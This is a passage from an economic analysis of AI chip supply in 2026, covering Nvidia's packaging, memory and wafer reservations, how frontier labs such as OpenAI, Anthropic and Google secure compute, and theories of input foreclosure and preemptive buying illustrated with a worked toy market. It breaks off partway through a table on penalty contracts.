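Nvidia's purchase commitments don't show how much capacity is left for others, so analysts try to estimate that from CoWoS wafers. In mid-2025 Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to use about 595,000 of them in 2026, roughly 60% of the world total of one million. About 510,000 would come from TSMC and the rest from outside packaging firms. The bank expected Broadcom to use about 15% of the total and AMD about 11%. DIGITIMES reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, and more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity through 2027.

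These estimates differ partly because analysts made them at different times. Nvidia raised its orders during 2025, and TSMC raised its plans for 2026. The sources also measure different things. DIGITIMES counted bookings, while Morgan Stanley forecast use. Some totals include ASE and Amkor, and others cover only TSMC. An analyst who sees Broadcom's order may not know whether the chips are for Google, Meta or OpenAI, though this uncertainty affects estimates of Nvidia's rivals' shares more than Nvidia's own.

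TSMC's total capacity matters just as much. The table below assumes that this capacity started 2026 at 70,000 CoWoS wafers a month and grew steadily to a year-end level of either 100,000, the middle of the earlier forecasts, or 130,000, the suppliers' figure from July.

| Nvidia's wafers from TSMC in 2026 | Share if TSMC reaches 100,000 a month | Share if TSMC reaches 130,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
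| 510,000 (Morgan Stanley) | 50% | 43% |
| 825,000 (middle of DIGITIMES's range) | 81% | 69% |

DIGITIMES's figure of 81% is hard to believe, because Broadcom and AMD alone would need more than the remaining 19%. The figure probably assumes a larger total or includes packaging done elsewhere. A share between half and two-thirds fits the evidence best for 2026.

For 2027, TSMC's total packaging capacity matters more than each customer's share of it. If capacity grows from 130,000 wafers a month to between 200,000 and 250,000, TSMC will process about 2.0 to 2.3 million wafers over the year, up from about 1.2 million in 2026. Half of that would give Nvidia about a million wafers, as many as Morgan Stanley expected the whole world to use in 2026. TSMC's other customers would get 1.0 to 1.1 million, up from about 600,000 if they had half in 2026. They could therefore get 65–90% more packaging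 without increasing their share, although the number of chips would grow by less because packages are getting larger.

Nvidia is also paying suppliers to build capacity outside TSMC. In October it announced deals with six suppliers to reserve capacity at nearly every stage of its supply chain through 2028, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026). Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) reprints Nvidia's November announcement of further commitments. Amkor will receive nearly $3 billion for packaging plants in Arizona and South Korea, under agreements that include prepayments. SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging firm, will use several billion dollars from Nvidia to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by mid-2029. Kinsus, which makes substrates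 (the small boards that packages sit on), plans to raise its capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level by the third quarter of 2028.

Because SPIL's new lines are dedicated to Nvidia, a rival can't use them without Nvidia's agreement, even if Nvidia's orders fall short. But SPIL might not have built those lines without Nvidia's money, whereas a booking of TSMC's existing CoWoS lines takes wafers that AMD or Broadcom could have used that same month. Debora Shoquist, Nvidia's head of operations, called the supply chain "a strategic advantage" in the November announcement, and both kinds of booking contribute to that advantage.

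### Who else has reserved capacity?

Nvidia's largest agreement with a single partner may be its July 2026 partnership with SK Group, nominally worth more than $500 billion. Only letters of intent back the partnership, so most of that sum should not appear in Nvidia's accounts until Nvidia and SK Hynix sign supply contracts. Nvidia's commitments rose by $111 billion in the three months after July, so some of the letters may already have become contracts, but neither company has published enough to confirm this.

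Broadcom appears to have the strongest position after Nvidia. It helps other companies turn their designs into finished chips, then orders the wafers, packaging and memory for them. It works on chips for Google, its best-known customer, as well as Meta and OpenAI. In March 2026 its chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that Broadcom had secured the leading-edge wafers, HBM and substrates it needed through 2028. Broadcom's $200 billion memorandum of understanding with Samsung is no firmer than the SK letters, but it gives the makers of custom chips a large prospective source of memory that doesn't pass through Nvidia.

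Cloud companies also reserve memory, with some agreements running into 2028. Much of it is ordinary server DRAM, which every data centre needs however many accelerators it has. Google and Amazon also need HBM for their own accelerators. A cloud company with its own memory contracts can protect itself against price rises and, in some cases, supply the memory for chips that another firm assembles. When chip designers and cloud companies book more memory, phone and computer makers are the first to run short. Scott argues that Apple has lost out, because memory accounted for more than the whole fall in its adjusted gross margin in the September quarter.

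### Why the bookings hurt rival chips more than rival labs

Suppose memory makers can supply HBM for 100 accelerators. Nvidia books enough for 60, and Google enough for 40. One lab trains on Nvidia's GPUs and another on Google's TPUs. If Nvidia then books enough for ten more, Google can make only 30 TPUs and loses a quarter of its sales. But the labs still have 100 accelerators to share, and the lab that wanted TPUs can try to buy the ten extra GPUs.

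The lab would still be worse off, because its engineers would have to rewrite software for a different chip, and it would pay Nvidia's prices. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia charges four times what its goods cost. But the lab would have chips, and Nvidia's capacity reservations keep a lab from the frontier only if Nvidia also refuses to sell to it, sells it too few chips, or charges more than it can pay.

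Nvidia has reasons to sell widely. In the quarter to July its data-centre revenue was $89 billion, of which $48.7 billion came from the largest cloud companies and $40.3 billion from smaller clouds, companies and governments. On the August call Kress listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Grok, Meta and Gemini among the closed models that run on its chips, along with eight families of open models. A supplier with many buyers can bargain harder than one that depends on a single large lab, and Nvidia would gain little by helping one lab win if that lab then switched to its own chips. The analyst Vivek Arya pointed out on the same call that both OpenAI and Anthropic are designing custom chips.

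Nvidia has even paid to keep some capacity open to smaller buyers. Before financing a new data centre, lenders usually want one customer to commit to renting all its compute for many years. Nvidia now guarantees some smaller AI clouds, or neoclouds, that it will pay for part of their capacity itself. These clouds can then borrow without promising all their compute to one lab, and Nvidia takes a share of the rental income above a minimum. This is profitable for Nvidia and leaves room for developers that could never sign a fifteen-year lease.

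Even so, Nvidia has to ration. In August Kress said that customers' forecasts implied its sales would double in the next fiscal year, but that supply would allow growth of only about 70%. Growth of 75%, the later forecast, would meet seven-eighths of that demand. The real shortfall may be smaller, since customers tend to exaggerate their needs in a shortage. Nvidia doesn't publish how it decides who waits, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats labs equally.

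Some labs seem to get more help than others. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations for a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million GPUs. It will also support the credit of another, unnamed lab for nearly 2 gigawatts. Kress said this was because the labs are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit can support. A lab that Nvidia doesn't back has to find a lender or cloud company that will take the risk, and in a shortage it could lose its place in the queue because of the delay.

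Yet the exclusivity in these deals applies to chips. The Ohio campus will house only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions, for 20 years. OpenAI remains free to put AMD's or its own chips elsewhere, and Anthropic can still buy from Nvidia. AMD and Broadcom lose the chance to sell into 4.25 gigawatts of data centres.

Chinese labs are a special case because export controls and Chinese policy limit Nvidia's sales to China. Sales of H200 accelerators there were less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the July quarter, and Nvidia assumes none in its forecast. The bookings would make little difference if Nvidia were free to sell there. Because of the restrictions, chips that Nvidia might have sold in China go to customers elsewhere.

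The argument that Nvidia's bookings mainly hurt other chip designers is weaker when a lab depends on one of those designers. Google's lab relies on TPUs, so a booking that limits Google's chip supply also limits its lab. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip needs wafers and memory that Nvidia also wants. Labs can protect themselves by using several kinds of chip. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so it would suffer badly only if several of its suppliers ran short at the same time.

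### Google as supplier and rival

Google designs TPUs, reserves the capacity to make them, trains its Gemini models on them and rents them to other companies through its cloud. Anthropic, one of its closest competitors, is among the largest customers. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Anthropic would have access to up to a million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due to come online in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic, Google and Broadcom announced several more gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027.

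Google, unlike Nvidia, therefore has to choose between using each TPU for its own research and renting it to Anthropic. Keeping the chip may improve Gemini and cause Anthropic to fall behind. Renting it out earns cloud revenue, and because Google owns shares in Anthropic, it gains when Anthropic does well. Renting to a competitor also makes demand for TPUs larger and steadier, which helps Google justify the capacity reservations that its own lab relies on.

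So far Google has chosen to sell a great deal of capacity. Its contracts presumably oblige it to deliver, and refusing to do so would scare off other cloud customers. But in a shortage, Google might be able to meet its contracts and still have to decide who got the extra capacity. Anthropic would have no claim on chips it had not already booked, so a designer's reservation could favour one lab over another without anyone breaking a contract.

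Anthropic has slightly reduced its dependence on Google by buying hardware directly from Broadcom. In December 2025, Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order for complete racks of TPUs and said it had ordered another $11 billion worth. This gives Anthropic the machines rather than a rental contract. But Google still owns the design, and Broadcom still has to secure the wafers and memory.

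Amazon is in a similar position to Google, although its own Nova models are not as close to the frontier. It designs Trainium, has invested in Anthropic and supplies most of the Trainium chips that Anthropic uses. It also buys huge numbers of Nvidia GPUs. The two companies announced in August that Amazon would deploy another 2 million by mid-2028, and many of these will serve customers that compete with each other.

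### How each lab gets its chips

Frontier labs get a share of reserved capacity in four main ways, often using several at once. A lab can design its own chip, rent compute from a cloud company, make a deal directly with a chip designer, or accept an investment from a supplier that wants its business.

| Lab | Own chip | Data centres and cloud suppliers | Direct deals with chip designers | Shares and warrants |
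|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU, with Broadcom | Its own | Nvidia, mainly for cloud customers | None |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, with Broadcom | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | Nvidia has invested; OpenAI can earn AMD shares |
| Anthropic | In design | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, and a cluster leased from SpaceX | Google, Broadcom, AMD | Amazon, Google and Nvidia have invested |
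| Meta | MTIA, with Broadcom | Mostly its own | Nvidia, AMD | Meta can earn AMD shares |
| SpaceXAI | Planned | Its own | Nvidia | Nvidia invested in its predecessor, xAI |

Designing a chip gives a lab the most control, but it takes years, and the lab still needs someone to book factory capacity. For Jalapeño, OpenAI relies on Broadcom's relationships with TSMC and the memory makers rather than ordering wafers itself, as Apple does for the iPhone. Tan's statement about supply through 2028 therefore matters to OpenAI as well as to Google. This reliance is also a weakness, because Broadcom has to divide its supply among several customers that compete with each other.

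A cloud contract is the quickest route because the cloud company has already booked the chips and often has a data center to put them in. OpenAI agreed in late October 2025 to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft, and within a week it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. The cloud company still holds the reservation, however, and may rent the same chips to a competitor when the contract ends.

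Direct deals let a lab influence what a designer builds and how much manufacturing capacity it reserves. OpenAI's agreement with AMD, announced in October 2025, covers 6 gigawatts of GPUs over several generations. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each. The shares become available in stages as OpenAI deploys AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches targets, the last of which is $600. AMD made a similar deal with Meta in February 2026, also for 6 gigawatts and up to 160 million shares.

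The warrant works like a large discount that AMD pays in its own shares. At $600 each, 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. By comparison, Nvidia says it earns about $40 billion per gigawatt of its Vera Rubin systems. AMD would probably not give away so much unless it badly needed a large customer. It needs one partly because a firm order from OpenAI makes it easier for AMD to commit money to TSMC and the memory makers. An established lab can therefore use its expected demand to get better terms and a share of the capacity a chip designer has reserved. A new lab has nothing similar to offer, however well its researchers could use the chips.

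Nvidia's investments run in the opposite direction, with the money going to the lab, which spends much of it on compute that contains Nvidia's chips. Kress acknowledged in August that some people would call this circular financing, but said that customers' demand was real and that Nvidia could redeploy the chips if a lab failed. For the labs, the result is similar to a discount, except that they give Nvidia equity in return. This is another way Nvidia's cash makes it harder for AMD and Broadcom to win customers.

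### Announced and installed gigawatts

Companies often describe these deals in gigawatts, meaning the electrical power that the equipment and its data centre will draw. Based on the Ohio figures of 4.25 gigawatts for about 1.5 million GPUs, one gigawatt supports roughly 350,000 GPUs. The table lists the main announcements.

| Lab and supplier | Announced | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Nvidia | About 12 GW, existing and planned | Through 2030 |
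| OpenAI and Broadcom | 10 GW | Second half of 2026 to the end of 2029 |
| OpenAI and AMD | 6 GW | First gigawatt from the second half of 2026 |
| Meta and AMD | 6 GW | First gigawatt from the second half of 2026 |
| Anthropic and Amazon | Up to 5 GW | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic, Google and Broadcom | Several GW | From 2027 |
| Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to 1 GW | No date given |

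OpenAI's announced deals with Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD add up to 28 gigawatts. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Even if that tripled again in 2026, OpenAI would have about a fifth of the announced total.

The same compute may also be announced twice, in a deal with a chip designer and again in a deal with the cloud company that will house it. Nvidia's 12 gigawatts, for instance, includes both existing and planned commitments. It probably covers the Ohio campus, and it will include some of the GPUs in Microsoft's or Oracle's data centres. Adding OpenAI's cloud contracts to the 28 gigawatts would therefore count some machines twice.

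Announced compute also needs buildings and power, which can take longer than chips. Huang said in August that companies often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. Nvidia expects the first part of the Ohio campus to be ready in its fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028, and Nvidia's guarantees take effect only as each phase meets its conditions. By contrast, the neoclouds expect to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. Installed machines can already train models, but Nvidia gives only the total, not how much each lab rents.

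An announced gigawatt of computing capacity also needs reserved wafers. If SemiAnalysis is right that a quarter of 2026's N3 phone wafers would make about 700,000 Rubin GPUs, one wafer yields about six GPUs, and a gigawatt takes about 55,000 wafers. OpenAI's 12 gigawatts would then need roughly 660,000, about one and a half times the N3 wafers that the whole phone industry was due to use in 2026. Nvidia would spread them over several years and newer nodes, so the total isn't impossible. But Nvidia's orders at TSMC, rather than OpenAI's announcement, reserve those wafers, and most of the supply commitments that Nvidia had disclosed by July end in January 2029, well before OpenAI's 2030 date for the 12 gigawatts.

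## When does it pay to buy up an input so that rivals go without?

Nvidia's orders roughly match what it expects to sell, and with its margins it would book a lot of capacity even if it had no competitors. But AMD and Broadcom can't use the memory Nvidia has booked. Foreclosure means denying rivals an input, or making it more expensive for them, so that they compete less well. Whether a firm would pay extra to foreclose rivals depends mostly on how many firms would share the benefit and how often new capacity comes up for sale.

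A made-up market shows why. If all the firms in it together sell Q units, the price is

P = 12 − Q

Unless stated otherwise, production costs nothing.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can hurt a competitor by undercutting its prices, but it sacrifices profit until the competitor gives up. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, described another strategy, making the competitor's inputs more expensive. Rivals with higher costs sell less, so the firm can raise its price or win customers at once, even if no rival leaves the market. It doesn't necessarily need more money than its rivals to do this.

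Profit is the gap between price and average cost, multiplied by the quantity sold. A firm that keeps selling the same quantity therefore gains if

rise in its selling price > rise in its own average cost

An example in *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) fits the made-up market well. A dominant firm sells alongside many small ones. Each small firm needs one special component for every unit it sells, and its other costs rise as it grows. Only 4 components exist, and the dominant firm buys 2 of them even though it has no use for them.

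| | Buys no components | Buys 2 of the 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 3 | 4 |
| Price of a component | 0 | 2 |
| Dominant firm's sales | 6 | 6 |
| Its average cost | 0 | 0.67 |
| Its profit | 18 | 20 |
| Small firms' sales | 3 | 2 |
| Small firms' profit | 4.5 | 2 |

The small firms bid up the price of the two remaining components. The dominant firm pays 4 for its two components, which adds 0.67 to the cost of each unit it sells, but the market price rises by 1. If it bought all four components, its profit would drop to 16, because the small firms would pay a great deal for the last few. So the most profitable strategy leaves rivals short but still in business.

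Salop (2005), in *Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers*, uses "naked overbuying" to mean buying an input only to deny it to rivals and then discarding it. He considers this unusual, since most firms that overbuy also use what they buy. Overbuying raises the price such a firm pays for its own supply too, so it works best for a firm that needs less of the input per unit of output than its rivals do.

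Buying up an input is also more likely to pay if the dominant firm makes part of it in-house. If the input's price rises by 10 and the firm makes 60% of what it needs, its average cost rises by about 4, while its rivals' cost of making one more unit rises by 10. A long-term contract at a fixed price should give the same protection.

In *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986), Krattenmaker and Salop brought this reasoning into antitrust law, arguing that courts were treating one phenomenon under several doctrines. A standard example is the aluminium maker Alcoa, which allegedly signed contracts that barred electric utilities from supplying its rivals. According to a 1987 magazine article, *Exclusion and Antitrust*, Alcoa was buying market power rather than electricity. A firm can use such exclusive-dealing contracts to shut rivals out without taking any of the input, whereas a firm that overbuys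 has to pay for every unit.

Nvidia's long-term memory contracts could protect it as in-house production would, but they don't seem to have shielded it much so far, since rising memory prices led it to cut its gross margin forecast. A lower margin doesn't prove that Nvidia lost money, because the condition above concerns dollars per chip. If an accelerator's cost rises from 25 to 30 and its price from 100 to 105, the margin falls from 75% to 71% but the profit is still 75. Nvidia would be better off only if its prices rose by more than about 5%. Even a larger increase wouldn't show that it was trying to hurt anyone, since other buyers were pushing up memory prices too.

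### One block of capacity for sale

A firm may also buy capacity to keep a newcomer out altogether, which economists call preemption. Suppose one firm, the incumbent, has the made-up market to itself. It sells 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36. A block of capacity then comes up for sale that is large enough for its owner to compete with the incumbent as an equal. If a newcomer buys it, each firm sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16.

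The newcomer would pay up to 16 for the block, since that is what it would earn by using it. The incumbent would pay up to 20, because it earns 36 if it keeps the newcomer out and only 16 if it doesn't. The incumbent therefore wins the block for a little over 16 and has about 20 left after paying for it. It already has all the capacity it needs, so it leaves the block idle.

Competition lowers an industry's total profit. If a monopolist would earn 36 and two competing firms would earn 32 between them, for example, the monopolist has more to lose from entry than a newcomer has to gain. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982, noting that a monopolist might invent a substitute for its own product to stop anyone else from owning it. *Preemption, Divestiture, and Forward Contracting* (1983) considers the same problem for raw materials, where a leading firm can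 buy new supplies before outsiders do. A capacity reservation similarly lets a firm buy future factory output before its rivals can.

The result depends on whether the winner can resell what it buys. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result assumes patents can't be resold. If they can, a newcomer that is better at research always patents first, and can then sell its patent to the incumbent or buy the incumbent's patent. The market still ends up as a monopoly, but not necessarily the incumbent's. In the example, a newcomer that could resell the block for 18 would bid 18 for it instead of 16, so preemption would cost more. Compute is fairly easy to pass on, since a company with spare accelerators can rent them out. Anthropic, for example, leases a whole cluster from SpaceX.

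### More blocks, and blocks sold in sequence

Preemption gets expensive when more than one seller offers capacity. Suppose two sellers each offer one block at the same time. The incumbent has to buy both to keep a newcomer out, and each seller can hold out for 16, because the newcomer would pay that much for one block if the incumbent had bought the other. The incumbent would therefore pay 32 to protect 20 of profit. Even with two newcomers waiting, one for each block, it would protect only 27, since three equal firms earn 9 each.

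If the blocks are sold one after another, however, the incumbent may pay less. A newcomer bidding for the first of two blocks expects that, if it wins, somebody else will probably win the second, leaving it as one of three firms, so it bids only 9. Rodriguez (1997) worked out the general case in *Auctions of Licences and Market Structure*, and the table applies his formula to the example.

| Blocks sold in sequence | Cost of buying them all | Incumbent's profit if it keeps everyone out | Its profit if it lets everyone in | What it does |
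|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 36 − 16 = 20 | 16 | Buys |
| 2 | 9 + 16 = 25 | 36 − 25 = 11 | 9 | Buys both |
| 3 | 5.76 + 9 + 16 = 30.76 | 36 − 30.76 = 5.24 | 5.76 | Lets everyone in |

The last block always costs 16, because a newcomer that won it would face only the incumbent. Each additional block adds to the total cost, so with enough blocks the incumbent does better by giving up. It then gives up from the start, because paying to keep out the first newcomer is pointless if it will let in the next two.

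Krishna (1993), in *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations*, found that the argument for lasting monopoly breaks down when many units of capacity become available in sequence. Deterring entry now changes the cost of deterring it later, sometimes so much that the monopolist blocks entry only at the last stage. The outcome depends on when capacity arrives, how much of it arrives early, how long firms spend buying capacity compared with the life of the industry, and how much they value future profits.

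Buying up capacity costs the incumbent more when it is sold in smaller units. Suppose each unit of capacity makes one unit of output. An outsider that buys one can sell its output at 5.5, so the incumbent has to pay about that much for every unit it keeps off the market. Seven units would cost it 38.5, more than the whole monopoly profit.

Selling capacity in stages can help newcomers, but it doesn't always. *Making Auctions for Transport Capacity to Roll*, which uses the Paris–Lyon railway route for its simulations, finds that an incumbent can block entry in a one-shot sale but may choose to let a rival in if the capacity is sold in tranches. In *Allocating essential inputs*, Rey and Salant (2024) studied an incumbent bidding for radio spectrum against an entrant with less of it or none, and found that both kinds of auction left one firm with too much.

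The seller may not want newcomers to win either. In the example, it collects 16 if it sells one block and 25 if it sells two, and the incumbent is the buyer in both cases. If it sells three, newcomers buy them all for 5.76 each and it collects only 17.28. Rodriguez found that a seller seeking the most revenue will often offer only as many licences as a monopolist would buy up. A chip supplier might hold back expansion for the same reason, but TSMC's heavy spending on new capacity suggests it isn't.

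### Who pays to keep a newcomer out?

Now suppose that two incumbents already share the market and one block comes up for sale. If a newcomer gets it, each incumbent's profit drops from 16 to 9. Each would therefore pay up to 7 to keep the newcomer out, but the newcomer would pay up to 9. The newcomer gets the block, even though the incumbents lose 14 between them.

Keeping the newcomer out is now a public good for the two incumbents. Both benefit whoever pays, so each would like the other to buy the block. They could agree to split the cost, but that would make them a cartel. This free-rider problem gets worse as the number of incumbents grows.

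| Firms in the market | Each earns now | Each earns after one more enters | Most that one incumbent would pay | Most that the newcomer would pay | Loss to all incumbents together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.76 | 3.24 | 5.76 | 9.72 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.94 | 1.06 | 2.94 | 5.31 |

With five incumbents, the newcomer would be willing to pay almost three times as much as any one of them. Rodriguez shows that when there is more than one incumbent, newcomers win every block, as long as profits don't fall too steeply with each new entrant.

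If profits fall steeply when a rival enters, the result can reverse. Suppose the firms sell identical products and undercut each other until nobody makes a profit. A newcomer would then earn nothing by entering a monopolist's market, so it would bid nothing, and the monopolist could buy up every block almost for free. Fierce competition after entry makes it easier for a monopolist to preempt rivals, but two incumbents that already compete this way have no profits to protect.

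Incumbents also bid against each other when they have a use for the capacity. *Entry Deterrence in a Duopoly Market* (Dana and Spier, 2007) models an outsider that makes its output before negotiating with two incumbents, who control distribution. Each incumbent bids both to profit from selling the extra output and to keep it from the other, which can raise bids as high as the market price. The outsider can therefore profit from entering even without a cost advantage or its own way to reach customers. By the same reasoning, a bidding war between chip designers would make building new capacity more attractive.

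### Equal firms or one hoarder

Preemption models usually start with an incumbent that is already large. *Competition for Scarce Resources* (Eső, Nocke and White, 2007) instead models firms that start out equal. The firms bid for a fixed amount of capacity and then compete to sell to consumers. Each unit of output costs a firm more to make than the last. Every unit of capacity goes to the firm that values it most, so the allocation maximises the firms' combined profit.

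When capacity is scarce, the firms divide it equally and use all of it. When it is plentiful, one firm buys much more than the others and leaves some of it idle, while the others get small amounts and use all of theirs.

In the made-up market with two firms, if making q units costs a firm q²/2 in total, the switch from an even split to hoarding happens at 5.6 units of capacity. Just below that level, each firm has 2.8 units and together they sell 5.6. Just above it, one firm gets 2 units and the other gets the rest but produces only 3.33, so total output drops to 5.33 and the price rises. Additional capacity can therefore reduce the amount that reaches customers. The problem remains even with an unlimited number of firms, because there is still one large hoarder.

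When capacity is very scarce, the firms care mainly about producing efficiently, which they do by splitting the work equally. When capacity is plentiful, they would compete their profits away if every firm used its share, so they earn more if one firm buys up the surplus.

The capacity threshold for hoarding rises with demand. Suppose there are 6 units of capacity and the threshold is 5.6, so one firm hoards. If demand grows by a quarter (P = 15 − Q), the threshold rises to 7 and the firms go back to equal shares. Eső and colleagues conclude that industries like this should be divided more unequally among firms in recessions than in booms.

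The current boom in AI chips looks more like the scarce case. Judging by the model, hoarding would be a greater danger if AI spending fell just as the N3 fabs planned for 2027 and 2028 reached full output. A chip designer with large, firm commitments would then hold more capacity than it could profitably use, and might leave some idle rather than release it to a rival.

This prediction depends on how firms acquire capacity. Eső and colleagues assume an efficient auction or free bargaining among the firms. They note that with constant costs and plentiful capacity, selling capacity one small unit at a time can produce more competition, for the reason Krishna gave.

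### Why a chip designer gains more than a lab

Nvidia is closer than any lab to being the single incumbent. It probably uses at least half of TSMC's packaging capacity, so it would get most of the benefit if AMD or Broadcom ran short. Few companies sell leading-edge wafers or HBM, too.

But suppliers keep adding capacity, both in packaging and in new N3 fabs. To keep its rivals short, Nvidia would have to outbid them for the new capacity every year, and Google and Amazon can afford to pay. The strategy is most promising for N3 wafers, whose supply grows in a few large steps, and least promising for packaging, whose supply grows almost continuously.

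Frontier labs are more like the five firms in the last row of the table. If OpenAI paid to keep a new lab out, it would bear the whole cost, while Google, Anthropic and Meta would get most of the benefit. The same is true of trying to deprive an existing competitor of chips.

Google's decision to rent TPUs to Anthropic fits this pattern. Suppose there are three equal labs, each earning 9, and one depends on another for its chips. Cutting off the customer would raise the supplier's profit by 7, from 9 to 16, but the customer would pay up to 9 in rent to stay in business, so the supplier earns more by renting. With only these two labs, cutting off the customer would be worth 20 to the supplier, more than the 16 the customer could pay. Google therefore has more reason to keep supplying Anthropic as long as OpenAI and other strong labs are around.

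This changes if labs expect the winner to take nearly everything. Krishna (1999), in *Auctions with endogenous valuations*, studied two equal bidders competing for many units of capacity sold in sequence. If the final payoff is convex, meaning each extra unit adds more to a firm's profit than the one before, one bidder ends up with all the capacity. Lower costs at larger scale don't guarantee that outcome.

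Akimitsu estimates that the use of frontier models is spread out today, which would be surprising if a small lead in compute brought most of the customers. However, a lab might believe that the first company to automate AI research will pull permanently ahead. It would then expect its payoff to rise more than proportionally with its compute, and might bid far more for compute than its current revenue justifies. Its rivals would probably believe the same and bid just as high, so chip suppliers could gain the most.

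### How AI chips differ from the models

In the preemption models, the incumbent buys capacity and leaves it idle. Nvidia turns the capacity it books into accelerators and sells them, which removes much of the motive for preemption while supply is short. Suppose the made-up market has only 4 units of capacity, so the price is 8. A firm with 3 units wants to buy the last one from a rival, who will ask for at least 8. If the firm uses the unit, it earns 8 and gains nothing. If it leaves the unit idle, the price rises to 9 and it earns 3 more on its other units, which is less than the 8 it spent.

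In a severe shortage, it doesn't pay to take capacity from an equally good rival, whether or not the buyer uses it. Nvidia may still outbid its rivals because its chips earn more per wafer, but this is ordinary competition for an input and doesn't require intent to harm them.

Preemption might still be profitable over a longer period. If AMD can't deliver enough chips this year, fewer developers will write software for them, and AMD's chips will be harder to sell even when capacity is plentiful again. The models above leave this out because their firms compete only once. This effect seems the most plausible reason for a chip designer to pay more for capacity than its own sales would justify.

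Fast growth makes a lead worth more now, because profits will be larger in later years. But it also raises the cost of keeping that lead. Capacity that is enough to shut out a rival in 2026 will be a much smaller share of the total in 2028, so the buyer has to keep buying each year, on top of what it has already spent.

In the models, capacity also goes to the highest bidder, but TSMC doesn't run auctions. It sets prices, judges its customers' forecasts and decides how much each one gets, so a newcomer may be unable to buy wafers even if it would pay more than Nvidia. But TSMC also checks customers' data centres, which makes it hard for a customer to buy wafers it doesn't need just to keep them from rivals.

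Limits on how much a newcomer can borrow strengthen the case for preemption the most. The newcomer in the example bids 16 because it expects to earn 16, but it may not be able to borrow that much. If it can raise only 8, the incumbent can buy the blocks from both sellers for about 16 and protect a profit of 20. At 16 per block, the same purchase would cost 32, more than the profit it protects. With two incumbents that would each pay up to 7, a newcomer that can raise only 6 can't outbid either, though each incumbent would still prefer the other to pay.

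Independent labs have weaker credit than Google and Amazon, and suppliers such as Micron now ask for large deposits. A lab with a strong plan for using compute could therefore lose capacity to a richer competitor that values it less. Cloud companies reduce this problem by buying chips and renting them to labs, and Nvidia reduces it with guarantees, but both help only the labs they choose to back.

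## When do long-term supply contracts exclude rivals, and when do they create supply?

A chip designer can lock rivals out of memory or packaging only if the suppliers agree, and a supplier normally gains from having more customers bid for its output. Most of the theory of exclusive dealing is about sellers who sign up customers so that rival sellers can't reach them. With AI chips, buyers sign up suppliers, so the buyer and seller roles in each model have to be swapped before it applies.

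### The Chicago objection

Aaron Director and Edward Levi, of the University of Chicago, argued in 1956 that such contracts should be unprofitable for a monopolist. A customer that promises never to buy from a rival gives up the rival's lower prices and will want compensation. The customer's loss is larger than the monopolist's gain, so the monopolist can't afford to compensate it. Richard Posner and Robert Bork developed the argument in the 1970s and concluded that antitrust law should ignore these contracts, as Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) recount in *Naked Exclusion*.

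For the reverse case, suppose a memory maker can produce 20 units. The first costs almost nothing to make, and the cost of each further unit rises steadily to 20 for the last. Any chip designer can earn 20 from each unit, before paying for the memory. If two designers compete for the memory, they bid the price up to 20, and the supplier makes all 20 units and earns 200 above its costs. If the supplier has promised to sell to only one designer, that designer does best by offering 10 a unit. The supplier then makes 10 units and earns 50, while the designer earns 100.

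The promise costs the supplier 150 and is worth 100 to the designer, so no payment would satisfy both. The difference of 50 is the value lost because the supplier no longer makes the other ten units.

The objection is most persuasive when suppliers are in a strong position, as memory makers are now. Micron (2026) reported a gross margin of 84.6% for the quarter to May 2026, up from 37.7% a year earlier. Hsiao (2026) reported that SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter. A supplier earning that much from competing customers would want a very large sum to turn most of them away.

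But the argument assumes that everyone who loses from the exclusion has a say in the contract. If the two designers sell to the same customers, keeping one out raises the price those customers pay, and nobody has to compensate them. That is why the incumbent in the earlier preemptive bidding example would pay 20 for a block of capacity worth only 16 to a newcomer. In AI, the customers paying the higher price would be cloud companies and labs.

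### A penalty for selling to someone else

In 1987 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton gave another answer to the objection, in which the rival provides the money. In their model, a seller and a customer agree on a penalty that the customer must pay if it switches to a new seller. With the roles reversed, a supplier agrees to pay an incumbent chip designer a penalty for selling a block of capacity to someone else.

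Suppose the incumbent values the block at 100, and a rival will arrive later whose value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. Without a contract, the two bid against each other and the winner pays the most the loser would have paid. The contract sets a price of 80 and a penalty of 70 if the supplier breaks it, so the supplier will sell to the rival only for 150 or more.

| Rival's value | Chance | Without the contract | With the contract |
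|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 50% | Incumbent gets the block | Incumbent gets the block |
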